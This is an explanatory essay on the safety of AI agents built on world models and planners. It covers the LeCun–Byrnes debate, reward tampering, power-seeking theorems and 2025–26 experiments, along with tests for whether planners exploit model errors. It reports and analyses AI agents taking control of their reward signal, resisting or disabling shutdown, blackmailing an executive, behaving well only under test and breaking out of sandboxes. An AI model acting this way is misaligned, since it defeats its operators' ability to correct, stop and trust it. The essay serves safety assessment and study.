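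The 2026 piece, which names LeCun's company AMI Labs among the efforts it criticises, also raises a problem with guardrails that have never been triggered. In most designs that combine a world model with reinforcement learning (training by reward), a reward term that has never fired has no influence on what the agent currently pursues. An explicit planner does somewhat better because it can apply the fixed term to every state in its rollouts. Beyond its planning horizon, however, it depends on the critic or a similar value estimate, which made up 97% of the score in the TD-MPC2 example. If no glass broke during training, that estimate does not reflect any penalty for breaking glass. An assessor can check for this problem by measuring how often each safety term was active in the training data.

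### Replies to Byrnes

In the comments under the 2023 post, one reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive latent states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the fixed cost harder to fool but saw two new difficulties. People would have to label lists of numbers that they can't read, and the meaning of those numbers would shift as the encoder kept learning, while the cost stayed fixed. The reader suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for the translations, and the people relying on them, to keep up. Engineers could pace the updates this way today by freezing the encoder between releases and retesting the cost after each update.

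Other commenters proposed better objectives, such as having the agent predict how people today, if well informed and free of coercion, would judge the future it plans to bring about. Byrnes agreed that the 2022 terms could be improved but knew of no version, including his own attempts, that gives strong reason to expect a safe agent.

One of Byrnes's own remarks in that discussion supports LeCun. A planner of this kind stores its world model and its critic separately, and engineers know where each one is and what it is for. Even if they can't interpret the numbers inside either one, they can intervene in ways that would be harder in a single large network.

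LeCun's public statements since then don't engage with the problem of writing the cost, but they do offer a general reason for calm. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report on the Seoul event, has LeCun saying that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity could not appear suddenly. If so, people would see bad behaviour in weaker agents and correct it. Byrnes is willing to assume that they would see it, and doubts that they could correct it. Researchers have fixed misbehaving game-players for decades by closing one loophole at a time, in small worlds where the programmer always has the last move. One such program learned to win at tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by playing so far away that its opponent's software crashed. The fix was easy because the program had no influence outside the game, whereas an agent with a bank account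 and an internet connection has many more loopholes and may notice people trying to close them. (It may also behave well whenever it expects a test, which matters when deciding whether to deploy it.)

A second AI system could score the agent's plans, such as a large language model, which knows a great deal about what people approve of. Byrnes expects a capable planner to find inputs that fool it, as a determined person with years to practise would. Some evidence for this comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. KataGo is an explicit planner with a learned value estimate, and the opponent had found positions that KataGo misjudged.

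Designers could also penalise plans that differ too much from the training data. Byrnes agrees that this would help but expects companies to weaken the penalty, because it also blocks the new ideas that make a capable planner worth building. That objection hardly applies to the arm, because clearing a table doesn't require new ideas. The arm's designers can set a high penalty with almost no loss of usefulness.

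Byrnes's case is weakest as a prediction. It shows that a particular proposal lacks a necessary part and that several obvious candidates for that part would fail, but a single good cost function would meet the objection. The 2026 piece says that a solution probably exists, because human brains choose actions by a similar method and people are often kind.

### Agents that take control of their reward

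LeCun and Byrnes both assume that people write the cost function. Many agents instead learn their goals from a reward signal. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent of this kind would probably take control of the signal.

Suppose a supervisor watches the arm and types scores into a computer, and the agent learns from them. Two explanations fit its experience equally well. The reward could depend on how clear the table is or on the number stored in the computer's memory. Ordinary scores can't distinguish these explanations, because the stored number always matches what the supervisor typed. The agent could test them by changing the stored number once and seeing what reward it receives. It would find that the reward depends on the stored number, and from then on its best plan would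 be to keep that number high permanently, including by preventing people from changing it back. The paper concludes that an agent able to do this would compete with people for resources, since more energy and better defences always make the reward a little more secure.

The argument assumes that the agent learns its goal and plans ahead. It also depends on several further assumptions, which the table paraphrases. The table's entries are judgements about each design and do not come from the paper.

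| Assumption | Goal-picture planner | Dreamer-style policy | Long-term planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns its goal from a reward signal | No; people supply the picture and the cost formula | Yes, during training | Only if people train it that way |
| It explains its surroundings at least as well as a person would | No | No | Yes, if it can do research |
| It weighs what an experiment would teach it against the cost | No; it minimises cost under the model it has | Not by planning; it runs no search when it acts | Probably |
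| It has no strong built-in preference for the intended explanation | Does not arise, since the formula already refers to the camera image | Unknown | Unknown, and disputed |
| Testing the two explanations costs little | No; it has no access to its own score | No; the game's controls do not reach the reward | Probably, if it has access to computers |
| Some available plan would secure the reward, and the agent could outwit anyone who tried to stop it | No | No | Assumed |

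The argument doesn't apply to the goal-picture planner, which never has to discover that only the signal counts. Its designers defined the cost in terms of what the camera will show, so a printed photograph of a clean table, held in front of the lens, would satisfy it as well as a clean table does. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't do this because it moves a few centimetres at a time, has no such photograph within reach and learned from recordings in which nothing like it happens. These reasons depend on the surroundings and the training data, so an assessor should check them again if either changes. A second camera, or a sensor in the tray, would make it much harder to satisfy the cost with a photograph.

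Dreamer 4 learned only from a fixed set of recordings, so it had no live reward signal to tamper with. The risk of tampering would be higher for an online version that received rewards while controlling a robot, but its policy would still need a way to affect the system that produces those rewards.

The most common reply is that a trained agent may not want reward at all. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner points out that reward, as usually used in training, strengthens whatever computation led to it. An arm that earns points for plates on the tray may come to pursue plates on trays and have no interest in the points, much as a person can enjoy food without wanting electrodes in the brain. In the table's terms, the agent could end up preferring the intended explanation after all. Byrnes responds that much of this literature discusses policies trained without planning,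 and that an agent may want the wrong thing without wanting the reward signal. Turner's argument does seem weaker for a planner whose program explicitly maximises predicted reward, as in MuZero or TD-MPC2. The learned reward predictor determines what such an agent aims for, so it matters a great deal whether the predictor responds to plates or to the number in memory.

For the company agent, the equivalent of the number in memory is whatever its owners use to measure success. If they use the balance in an accounting system that the agent can write to, an assessor should assume that the agent may alter it. Cohen and colleagues discuss ways to avoid this problem, including agents that imitate people and agents that plan only over short periods, but both lack some of what people want from a company agent.

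### Formal results on power-seeking

Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument. Turner and colleagues (2021) gave part of it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as the average success that an ideal agent could achieve from there, over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

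R is a reward function drawn from a distribution D of possible goals, V* is the total reward a perfect agent with that goal would collect starting from s, and γ is the same discount as before. The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction keeps the scale comparable as γ changes.

A small case shows why ideal agents tend to prefer powerful states. An agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If a goal gives each of the four final states a random score from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so for 75% of goals the agent does better by staying on. With 99 states available to an agent that stays on, the figure is 99%. The theorems replace the random draw with a symmetry argument. In environments with the right structure, swapping which states get which scores turns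 each goal that favours shutdown into a different goal that favours staying on, so at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown.

As an argument about AI, this becomes:

- For most possible goals, the best strategy keeps options open and avoids shutdown.
- A capable agent will follow something close to the best strategy for its goal.
- Its goal will not be one of the exceptions.
- Therefore it will probably avoid shutdown and gather resources.

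The argument depends most on its last premise, because designers do not choose goals at random. The arm's cost function scores only the predicted image a few steps ahead. Being switched off later does not affect that score, so the cost function does not favour preventing it. This could change if engineers added a learned value estimate and the training data included episodes that operators cut short. States near the operator's switch might then get a low value, and the arm might learn to keep people away from the switch. An assessor can look for this by comparing predicted values with and without a hand near the switch.

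The company agent fits the premises better. An agent that someone switches off in March cannot meet a December target for profit, research results or customer satisfaction. Its designers could add a term to its cost function that rewards accepting shutdown, but they would then have to ensure that the agent neither resists shutdown nor provokes it. That would again require writing a cost function that the agent's planner cannot exploit.

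Later papers relax the assumption that the agent is perfect. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a wide class of imperfect decision procedures, as long as changing some parameter can redirect them to different outcomes. In *Power-seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent had received in training. Under simplifying assumptions about how training selects a goal, they found that the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

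Philosophers have questioned how much follows from theorems about power-seeking. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) considered a rational agent with randomly chosen desires and found that it would lean towards plans that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the results only weakly support predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents would disempower humanity. Turner has also warned against treating results about optimal policies as predictions about trained networks. The theorems are best read as a reason to test agents with long horizons for resistance to shutdown, though they provide no estimate of how often it will happen.

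### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a standoff between people who expect powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly and seek power, and people who point out that humans and language models can plainly behave better than that. Much of the recent evidence is awkward for both groups because it concerns language models.

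Some language models have behaved in ways that look like what these arguments predict. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 language models in a fictional company as email assistants. When a model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it, it often blackmailed the executive, in up to 96% of runs for one model. Palisade Research (2025) gave language models simple mathematical problems and warned them that the computer was about to shut them down. Some models disabled the shutdown script, occasionally even after being told to allow the shutdown.

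It is not fully clear why some models resisted shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) repeated the shutdown experiment with an added sentence saying that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models they tested complied. This suggests that the models had misjudged which instruction mattered more, not that they had a drive to survive. A model that makes this mistake may still fail to shut down when an operator needs it to, so an assessor should test shutdown under vague instructions as well as clear ones.

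The same disagreement arose over a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun's explanation that "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents, and called the incidents entirely preventable. Better sandboxes would have helped, but the incident also fits the failure Byrnes describes, in which an agent does what it was asked in a way its operators never intended. LeCun's diagnosis explains why the agents got out, but not why breaking in scored well as a way to do the task.

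It is uncertain how far any of this applies to explicit planners. Byrnes excludes language models from his argument because they choose their words mostly by imitating human text and less because of reward training, though he suspects that reward training makes them more ruthless. If he is right about imitation, a chatbot's politeness is weak evidence of how a planner with a written cost function would behave. Blackmail by a chatbot may be weak evidence too, since the chatbot could be imitating stories in which threatened machines do such things.

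Explicit planners have so far had no opportunity to seek power. The latent-space planners described earlier pushed blocks, moved cups and crossed simulated mazes, and none of those tests gave the agent access to its off switch, its cost function or a person it could persuade. Their success rates are therefore not evidence either way about resistance to shutdown. The tests do provide early evidence about search and scoring. In the maze tests by Liu and colleagues, the longest searches found plans that looked better but were not, as Byrnes's argument requires, although the consequences were trivial.

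## Testing whether the world model predicts what matters

Even a well-written penalty for breaking the glass has no effect if f wrongly predicts that the gripper will miss it. An assessor therefore needs to test the predictions separately, because the agent's success rate, as Yin and colleagues point out, measures the model and the planner together. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) adds that replanning raises success even when the scoring of plans stays the same.

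The measurements below come from small planners in simulation. Most involve one of four tasks: Push-T, Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm), Reacher (swinging a jointed arm to a target) and Two-Room (getting from one room to another).

### One-step error, rollout error and calibration

The usual score is one-step error. The assessor takes recordings that the engineers kept out of training, gives f an encoded observation and the recorded action, and measures the squared distance between f's prediction and the encoding of the next observation. To measure rollout error, the assessor starts f from a real encoded observation and runs it for H steps under the recorded actions, using each prediction as the input to the next step. The assessor then compares the last predicted z with the encoding of the real observation at that step.

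Small errors can grow quickly over a rollout. Suppose f misplaces the gripper by 1 mm at every step, and each step also multiplies the error already present by k. After H steps the error in millimetres is

$$e_H = 1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{H-1}$$

Suppose each step of a rollout multiplies the existing error by a factor k and adds 1 mm. After ten steps, the error is 10 mm if k = 1, 26 mm if k = 1.2, and only 4.5 mm if k = 0.8. The factor depends on the situation. Different predictions tend to converge for a plate sliding along a rail, but diverge for a glass about to tip. An assessor should therefore report rollout error separately for each horizon and each kind of situation. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this calculation for linear models, in which the error added at each step also grows as the rollout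 moves away from the training data.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events happen. Suppose f gives each of 1,000 candidate plans a 10% chance of hitting the glass. If about 100 of them do hit it, f is well calibrated for those plans. But the planner doesn't choose among them at random. It may prefer 50 plans that look good because f predicts the wrong position for the glass, and 20 of those 50 may hit it. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that good calibration on average does not show that predictions for the selected plans are well calibrated, and that the studies they reviewed do not establish calibration on rare hazards. An assessor can check the selected plans separately, but only if f outputs probabilities. Many latent-space planners return a single z and no probability.

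### How a prediction error becomes a bad choice

Suppose the arm considers three plans.

| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost | Predicted minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the glass | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Take a wide detour | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Lift the plate over the glass | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The planner passes close to the glass because that path has the lowest predicted cost, 2, but its true cost is 9. The detour would have cost 4, so the regret is 5.

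You and colleagues prove a limit on regret. Write D̂(u) for the predicted cost of plan u and D(u) for its true cost. Let û be the plan the planner chooses, u\* the best plan it considered, and g the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the plans considered. Then

$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le 2g$$

The proof takes one line:

$$D(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat D(\hat u) + g \;\le\; \hat D(u^*) + g \;\le\; D(u^*) + 2g$$

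The first and last steps hold because no gap exceeds g. The middle step holds because the planner chose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. In the example g is 7, so the limit is 14. Regret would reach 14 only if f underestimated the cost of the chosen plan by 7 and overestimated the cost of the best plan by 7.

The direction of an error matters too. You and colleagues also show that regret is at most the overestimate of the best plan's cost plus the largest underestimate of any plan's cost, which here is 1 + 7 = 8. They conclude that only underestimates do harm, which is nearly right. Overestimating a bad plan's cost does no harm, because the planner should avoid that plan anyway. Overestimating the best plan's cost can lead the planner to choose a worse one, but only an underestimate can make the chosen plan cost more than f predicted.

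*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper limit on regret. Adding the same amount to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the planner's choice. The paper therefore uses the adjustment of this kind that brings the predicted costs closest to the true ones, and takes the largest remaining error. Regret is at most twice that error. In the example, f has the first two plans in the wrong order, so the best adjustment brings all three predicted costs to practically 6.5. The largest remaining error is 2.5, so the limit is 5, which equals the actual regret.

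These limits compare only the plans the planner considered, scored by the agent's own cost function. If every one of those plans knocks over the glass, or the cost function ignores the glass, regret can be zero even though the glass breaks.

### Why average error on recordings is a poor guide

One-step error is averaged over recorded situations, but g depends on the plans in the search. Suppose contact with a glass occurs in 0.1% of the recorded steps but in 50% of the steps in the planner's candidate plans, and f is wrong only during contact. If those errors are equally large in both sets, the average error is 500 times higher on the candidates than on the recordings. If the recordings contain no contact, f can be exactly right on every recorded step and arbitrarily wrong about contact, so even an average error of zero on the recordings puts no limit on g.

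The score also depends on the encoder. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose encoder had collapsed, giving nearly the same z for every picture. Its prediction error was four orders of magnitude lower, but its success rate fell on every task.

Validation error can also be misleading for healthy models, though less dramatically. You et al. trained world models on Push-T and Two-Room with two training objectives and three random seeds for each. On Push-T, three models differing only in seed had validation errors of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, and success rates that ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A second score measured how well predicted rollouts matched real ones on states that the planner's candidates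 could reach. Its rank correlation with success was 0.62. During one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation error succeeded in 90% of attempts, while the checkpoint just before it succeeded in 98%.

Three seeds is a small sample, and one weak model accounts for part of the spread on Push-T. Choosing models by the second score also worked no better than choosing them by success rate. The theory shows that a low average error does not guarantee good plans, but it does not show that the average is useless. Lu and colleagues continued training six model-task pairs in three ways each and measured how much the choice of plans improved. Reductions in ordinary prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.61 with that improvement, compared with 0.82 for reductions in the part of the error that can change the planner's choice.

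The same fall in prediction error can come with very different improvements in planning. Prediction error fell by 23% both for a DINO-WM model on Push-T and for a LeWorldModel on Cube. On Push-T, training closed 57% of the gap between the plans originally chosen with the model and those that would have been chosen using the true outcomes. On Cube it closed 8%, which could be chance. Choosing a model by its prediction error can even favour the wrong one. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes runs in which this selected against the property that planning depended on.

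### Checking that the latent state keeps the hazards

An assessor can start from the harms instead of the score, by listing the facts that a safe choice depends on. For the arm, the list might begin like this:

| Hazard variable | Controlled change | What the agent should do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the glass | Move it 5 cm | Take another path |
| Whether the glass is full | Empty it and put it back | Allow more speed or tilt |
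| A hand near the tray | Bring in a dummy hand | Stop or keep away |
| A hand out of sight | Slide the dummy hand behind a box | Keep avoiding that area |
| Whether a plate is fragile | Swap china for plastic | Change the grip |

Engineers can next test whether z contains these facts by training a small network, called a probe, to read one variable from z. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the result. If a hand appears in 20 of 1,000 pictures, a probe that always answers "no hand" is 98% accurate, but its hazard recall, the share of real hazards it finds, is zero.

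A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If full glasses always stood on the left in the recordings, the probe may be detecting position rather than fullness. To check this with a controlled change, the assessor empties the glass, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the probe's output changes. Wang and colleagues list probes, hazard recall and interventions together as the minimum evidence about a latent state. The assessor should repeat the tests on the z that f predicts several steps ahead, since information about the hand may be present in the encoder's output but missing from f's predictions.

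In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained a LeWorldModel on a simple game in which the agent moves a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around. For pairs of images, they compared the distance between the two latent states with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red ball, which the agent had to steer. The encoder had not collapsed, but it had kept only one of the two positions needed for planning. The agent's success rate was 1.1%, and it rose to 92.4% after they added a training signal that made the balls' positions recoverable from the latent state.

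Their other results show a limit of this distance test. On Reacher and Cube the correlations were also close to zero (0.01 and 0.02), yet the ordinary LeWorldModel succeeded in about 85% and 66% of attempts. A low correlation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing, and a probe might still find it. Even when a probe reads the hand's position correctly, the position may affect the distance between latent states so little that a cost based on that distance barely changes. The assessor needs both tests, and neither can reveal a hazard that isn't on the list.

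### Testing actions that nobody recorded

A world model can represent the position of a glass correctly and still mispredict what a fast swing will do to it. Testing this requires trying several actions from the same starting point, which ordinary recordings don't contain. Min and colleagues used a simulator to restore exactly the same state many times, ran a different sequence of actions each time, and compared the simulated outcomes with the model's predictions.

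This lets an assessor split the error into a part shared by all the plans and a part that differs between them. For example, the error is shared if f places every plan's end point 5 cm too far right, but differs if f misplaces only the end points of the fast plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task that Min and colleagues tested, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differing part improved the choice of plans more than correcting the shared part did. They made these corrections using the true outcomes, which no working agent has. In a separate test on LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more. Because the more useful correction varies, an assessor should measure both parts.

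The same method shows whether f responds correctly to actions. Min and colleagues used a score on which 0 is perfect and 1 is what a model would get by predicting the same outcome for every action. On Push-T, DreamerV3 scored 0.84 after one model step and 1.34 after five, which is worse than if it had ignored the actions. Its predicted futures differed from one another by about the right amount but in the wrong directions, so somebody watching them could easily think the model was predicting the effects of actions well.

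The choice of test actions affects the result. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* found that the models ranked plans better than chance on three of four tasks, but ranked the planner's own final candidates least well. A test that uses only random actions would therefore make the model look better than it is in use. For the arm, a reasonable set would include:

- candidates from the start and the end of the planner's search
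- movements faster than any in the recordings
- near misses and deliberate collisions, with a plastic glass on a marked spot

Nobody can restore the starting state exactly on a real table, so the assessor should repeat each action several times to see how much the outcome varies by chance. A simulator avoids this problem but has its own errors, especially for liquids and contact, so a world model that matches the simulator on a spill may still be wrong about real water.

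### Counting the errors that change a decision

Most prediction errors change nothing the agent does. Wang and colleagues use the term "decision-critical error" for one that changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans the rules allow, which of them look safest, which one the agent selects or how much margin it expects to have. They write the test as

$$\text{DCE}(M, M') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(M, z, \mathcal{A}) \neq G(M', z, \mathcal{A}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

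M is a reference model, M′ is the model under test, 𝒜 is the set of plans, and G lists the safety-relevant facts that follow from a model's predictions. An assessor who can carry out the plans can use the real outcomes in place of M. If M is the previous release, the test also shows, without moving a robot, whether retraining has changed any safety-relevant decisions.

Suppose a rule requires the arm to stay at least 10 cm from the glass, and f overestimates every distance by 2 cm. The error doesn't change the decision for a plan that passes at 12 cm, but if a plan passes at 9 cm, f predicts 11 cm and the planner allows a forbidden movement. Lu and colleagues' measure is unaffected by an error that shifts every cost equally. That is right when the planner only looks for the lowest cost, but such an error can be dangerous when there is a fixed safety limit.

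To do the count, the assessor saves the planner's candidate plans at many starting points and runs each one in a simulator. Three numbers are worth reporting: how many forbidden plans f allowed, how many permitted plans it rejected, and how often the agent chose a harmful plan when it had a harmless one. Lu and colleagues used 128 candidates at each of about 200 to 300 starting points per task. To tell whether f or the cost function caused a bad choice, they applied the same cost function to the true outcomes and checked whether the planner would then have chosen well. Before the extra training, f's predictions caused bad choices at 28% to 94% of the starting points, depending on the model and task, and the cost function caused them at no more than 20%.

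Min and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Cube. They found that the cost function ranked plans hardly better than chance, even when given the true outcomes. The two groups may disagree because Min and colleagues looked at the ranking of all 300 plans, while Lu and colleagues looked only at the top-ranked plan.

Counts like these can show changes that a success rate misses. For the DINO-WM model on Push-T, the extra training cut the share of bad choices caused by predictions from 49% to 20%, but the success rate with replanning barely changed, going from 91% to 90%. The agent could apparently correct most of its bad choices on the next attempt. That is possible when pushing a block on a table, but not when a mistake can't be undone, such as spilling water.

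A count of zero applies only to the planner, horizon and search budget that produced the candidates. If f wrongly predicts that a very fast swing is safe, but the search never proposes such a swing, the error will not appear in the count, though it may appear once the planner draws more samples.

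## Testing whether the planner exploits the model's errors

A planner that draws more samples is more likely to find a good plan, but also more likely to find one that f overrates. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, a wider search on Push-T raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. Beyond some point, though, a longer search can keep lowering the predicted cost while the real result gets worse. The evidence for this comes from simulated navigation and manipulation, with planners similar to the one that controls the arm.

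### Why a longer search can give a worse plan

Model exploitation starts when CEM selects the plans with the lowest predicted costs. These include good plans, but also plans whose costs f underestimates.

The mix depends on how much the true costs and the errors vary among the candidates. In the simplest case the two are independent and follow bell curves. The share of a difference in predicted cost that is real is then, on average,

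$$\text{real share} = \frac{\text{variance of true costs}}{\text{variance of true costs} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Suppose the true costs of the arm's first candidates have a spread of 10 cm and f's errors have a spread of 3 cm. The real share is 100/109, or 92%. After several rounds, all the candidates are decent detours, and the spread of their true costs is only 2 cm. If the spread of the errors is still 3 cm, the real share is 4/13, or 31%, and most of any further predicted improvement comes from f's errors.

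In this simple case, more search is wasteful but harmless, because a lower predicted cost still means a slightly lower true cost on average. The harm comes from CEM sampling each new batch around the survivors. If fast swings survived because f predicted too low a cost for them, the next batch will contain more fast swings, some even faster and further from anything in the recordings. The errors can then grow faster than the plans improve.

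Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the real share on Wall, a simulated task in which the agent has to go through a door to reach the other side of a wall. The real share fell from 85% at the tenth iteration of CEM to 44% at the twentieth.

Gradient planners have the same problem. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, ε. The direction in which the planner changes the actions a is then

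$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \varepsilon$$

The first term on the right improves the plan, and the second only makes the model's prediction for it more optimistic. In the maze tests, the first ten steps lowered the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

A policy that trains inside a world model can exploit it too. Ha and Schmidhuber found that some controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the model of the fireball game from producing fireballs. These movements were useless in the real game. The researchers reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random.

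### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues turned this into a test. An assessor can run it as follows:

1. Collect problems, each with a start and a goal, that a simulator can restore exactly. About 50 are enough for a first look.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual settings, and save its current plan after every iteration.
3. For each saved plan, reset the simulator to the start and carry out the whole plan without replanning.
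4. Record whether the plan reached the goal, its predicted cost, and its true cost, which is the same cost function applied to the state the plan really reached.
5. Compute the adversarial rate:

$$\text{adversarial rate} = \frac{\text{problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails}}{\text{problems solved at some iteration}}$$

The term "adversarial plan" comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a classifier. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence. An adversarial plan likewise reaches the goal in the model's prediction but not in reality.

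On Wall they used DINO-WM, its standard CEM planner and 148 problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Of the 122 problems the planner had solved at some iteration, the plan after 30 iterations failed on 64. Success fell to 28% when they ran the search for 60 iterations. The table gives the adversarial rate for all thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, with the number of problems lost out of those solved at some iteration. MPPI is the path-integral planner described earlier, JEPA-WM is another latent world model, and a dash marks a combination they did not test.

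| Task and world model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher, LeWorldModel | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| Two-Room, LeWorldModel | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
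| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

Seven of the thirteen failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and two still solved all of theirs. The world model DINO-WM is in both groups, so an assessor can't assume that a model's result on one task will hold on another.

The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage somewhat, because thirty plans give the planner thirty chances to solve a problem, and some of those solutions will be lucky. On Cube with CEM, the rate counts 25 problems as lost, but the final plans solved only about eight fewer than the plans from the best single iteration (64% of 200 against 68%). On Wall, the rate counts 64 as lost, but the final plans solved only about 25 fewer. An assessor should therefore report success, predicted cost and true cost at every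 iteration alongside the rate. If the true cost rises while the predicted cost falls, luck is unlikely to explain the lost solutions.

The Wall result also comes from an unusual fault in the released training data: the agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, with a normal validation error, and the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success to 82%. Wall is therefore a poor guide to how often exploitation happens in general, but it shows that the test can reveal a data fault that did not show up in the validation error.

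### Was it exploitation or a weak search?

A planner can also fail because it never found a good plan, and that calls for the opposite remedy. *IMWM* (2026) tested this by replacing the learned model f with the simulator, which gave the planner perfect predictions, while keeping the search budget and cost function the same. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse than with the learned model.

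Yin and colleagues kept the world model and changed the search. They made the planner choose one action per model step and hold it throughout the step, which cut failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 attempts. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without changing the model. These include failures where the first planner missed a better plan and failures where it chose a plan because the model overrated it.

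An assessor can tell the two cases apart using a plan known to work, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal picture. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) scores such a plan with the planner's own cost function. If the known plan has a lower predicted cost than the one the planner chose, the search missed it. If the planner's choice has the lower predicted cost but fails when executed, the error is in the scoring, either in f or in the cost function. *Search or Scoring?* found that a larger search helps only when the search is at fault. Once the model's errors are large, CEM picks the actions that the model overrates most, and a larger search makes this worse.

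*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) reports a Push-T search in which CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the expert's (4.40 versus 4.75), using actions up to 2.32 times as large. This pattern is a reason to execute the plan and check whether it works, but it doesn't prove that the planner exploited a model error, because a plan can differ from the expert's and still succeed.

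### The model's own scores barely help

Recognising an adversarial plan without executing it would save a lot of effort. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tried to distinguish the later plans that failed from those that still worked. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

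Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest state in the training data did no better than chance on either task. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Scores based on the size of the planned actions reached at most 0.63 on Wall, where many bad plans used oversized actions, and 0.56 on Cube, where few did.

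This makes sense because the planner chooses plans whose predicted futures look like success. For 95% of the adversarial plans on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real picture would be. If f wrongly predicts that the gripper misses the glass, the predicted final state is an ordinary cleared table with an upright glass, with nothing unusual to detect.

### Limiting the actions or the search

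The table compares the remedies that Tian and colleagues tried with CEM. Each figure is the success rate of the final plan without replanning, and a dash means they report no result.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | Two-Room | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% | – |
| Actions kept within the trained range | 52% | 61% | 70% | The range of the training data |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% | 77% | Separate problems to choose the stopping point |
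| Ensemble penalty | 61% | – | – | Four more trained predictors |
| Inverse-dynamics check on each action | 64% | 71% | 78% | One small extra network |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% | One small extra network |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% | – | – | Knowing what was wrong with the data |

The simplest remedy is to keep every action within the range of the training data. This blocks oversized movements, but the planner can still choose familiar movements in an order that f mispredicts. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The limit can also block useful actions, which may be why success fell on Cube and Two-Room.

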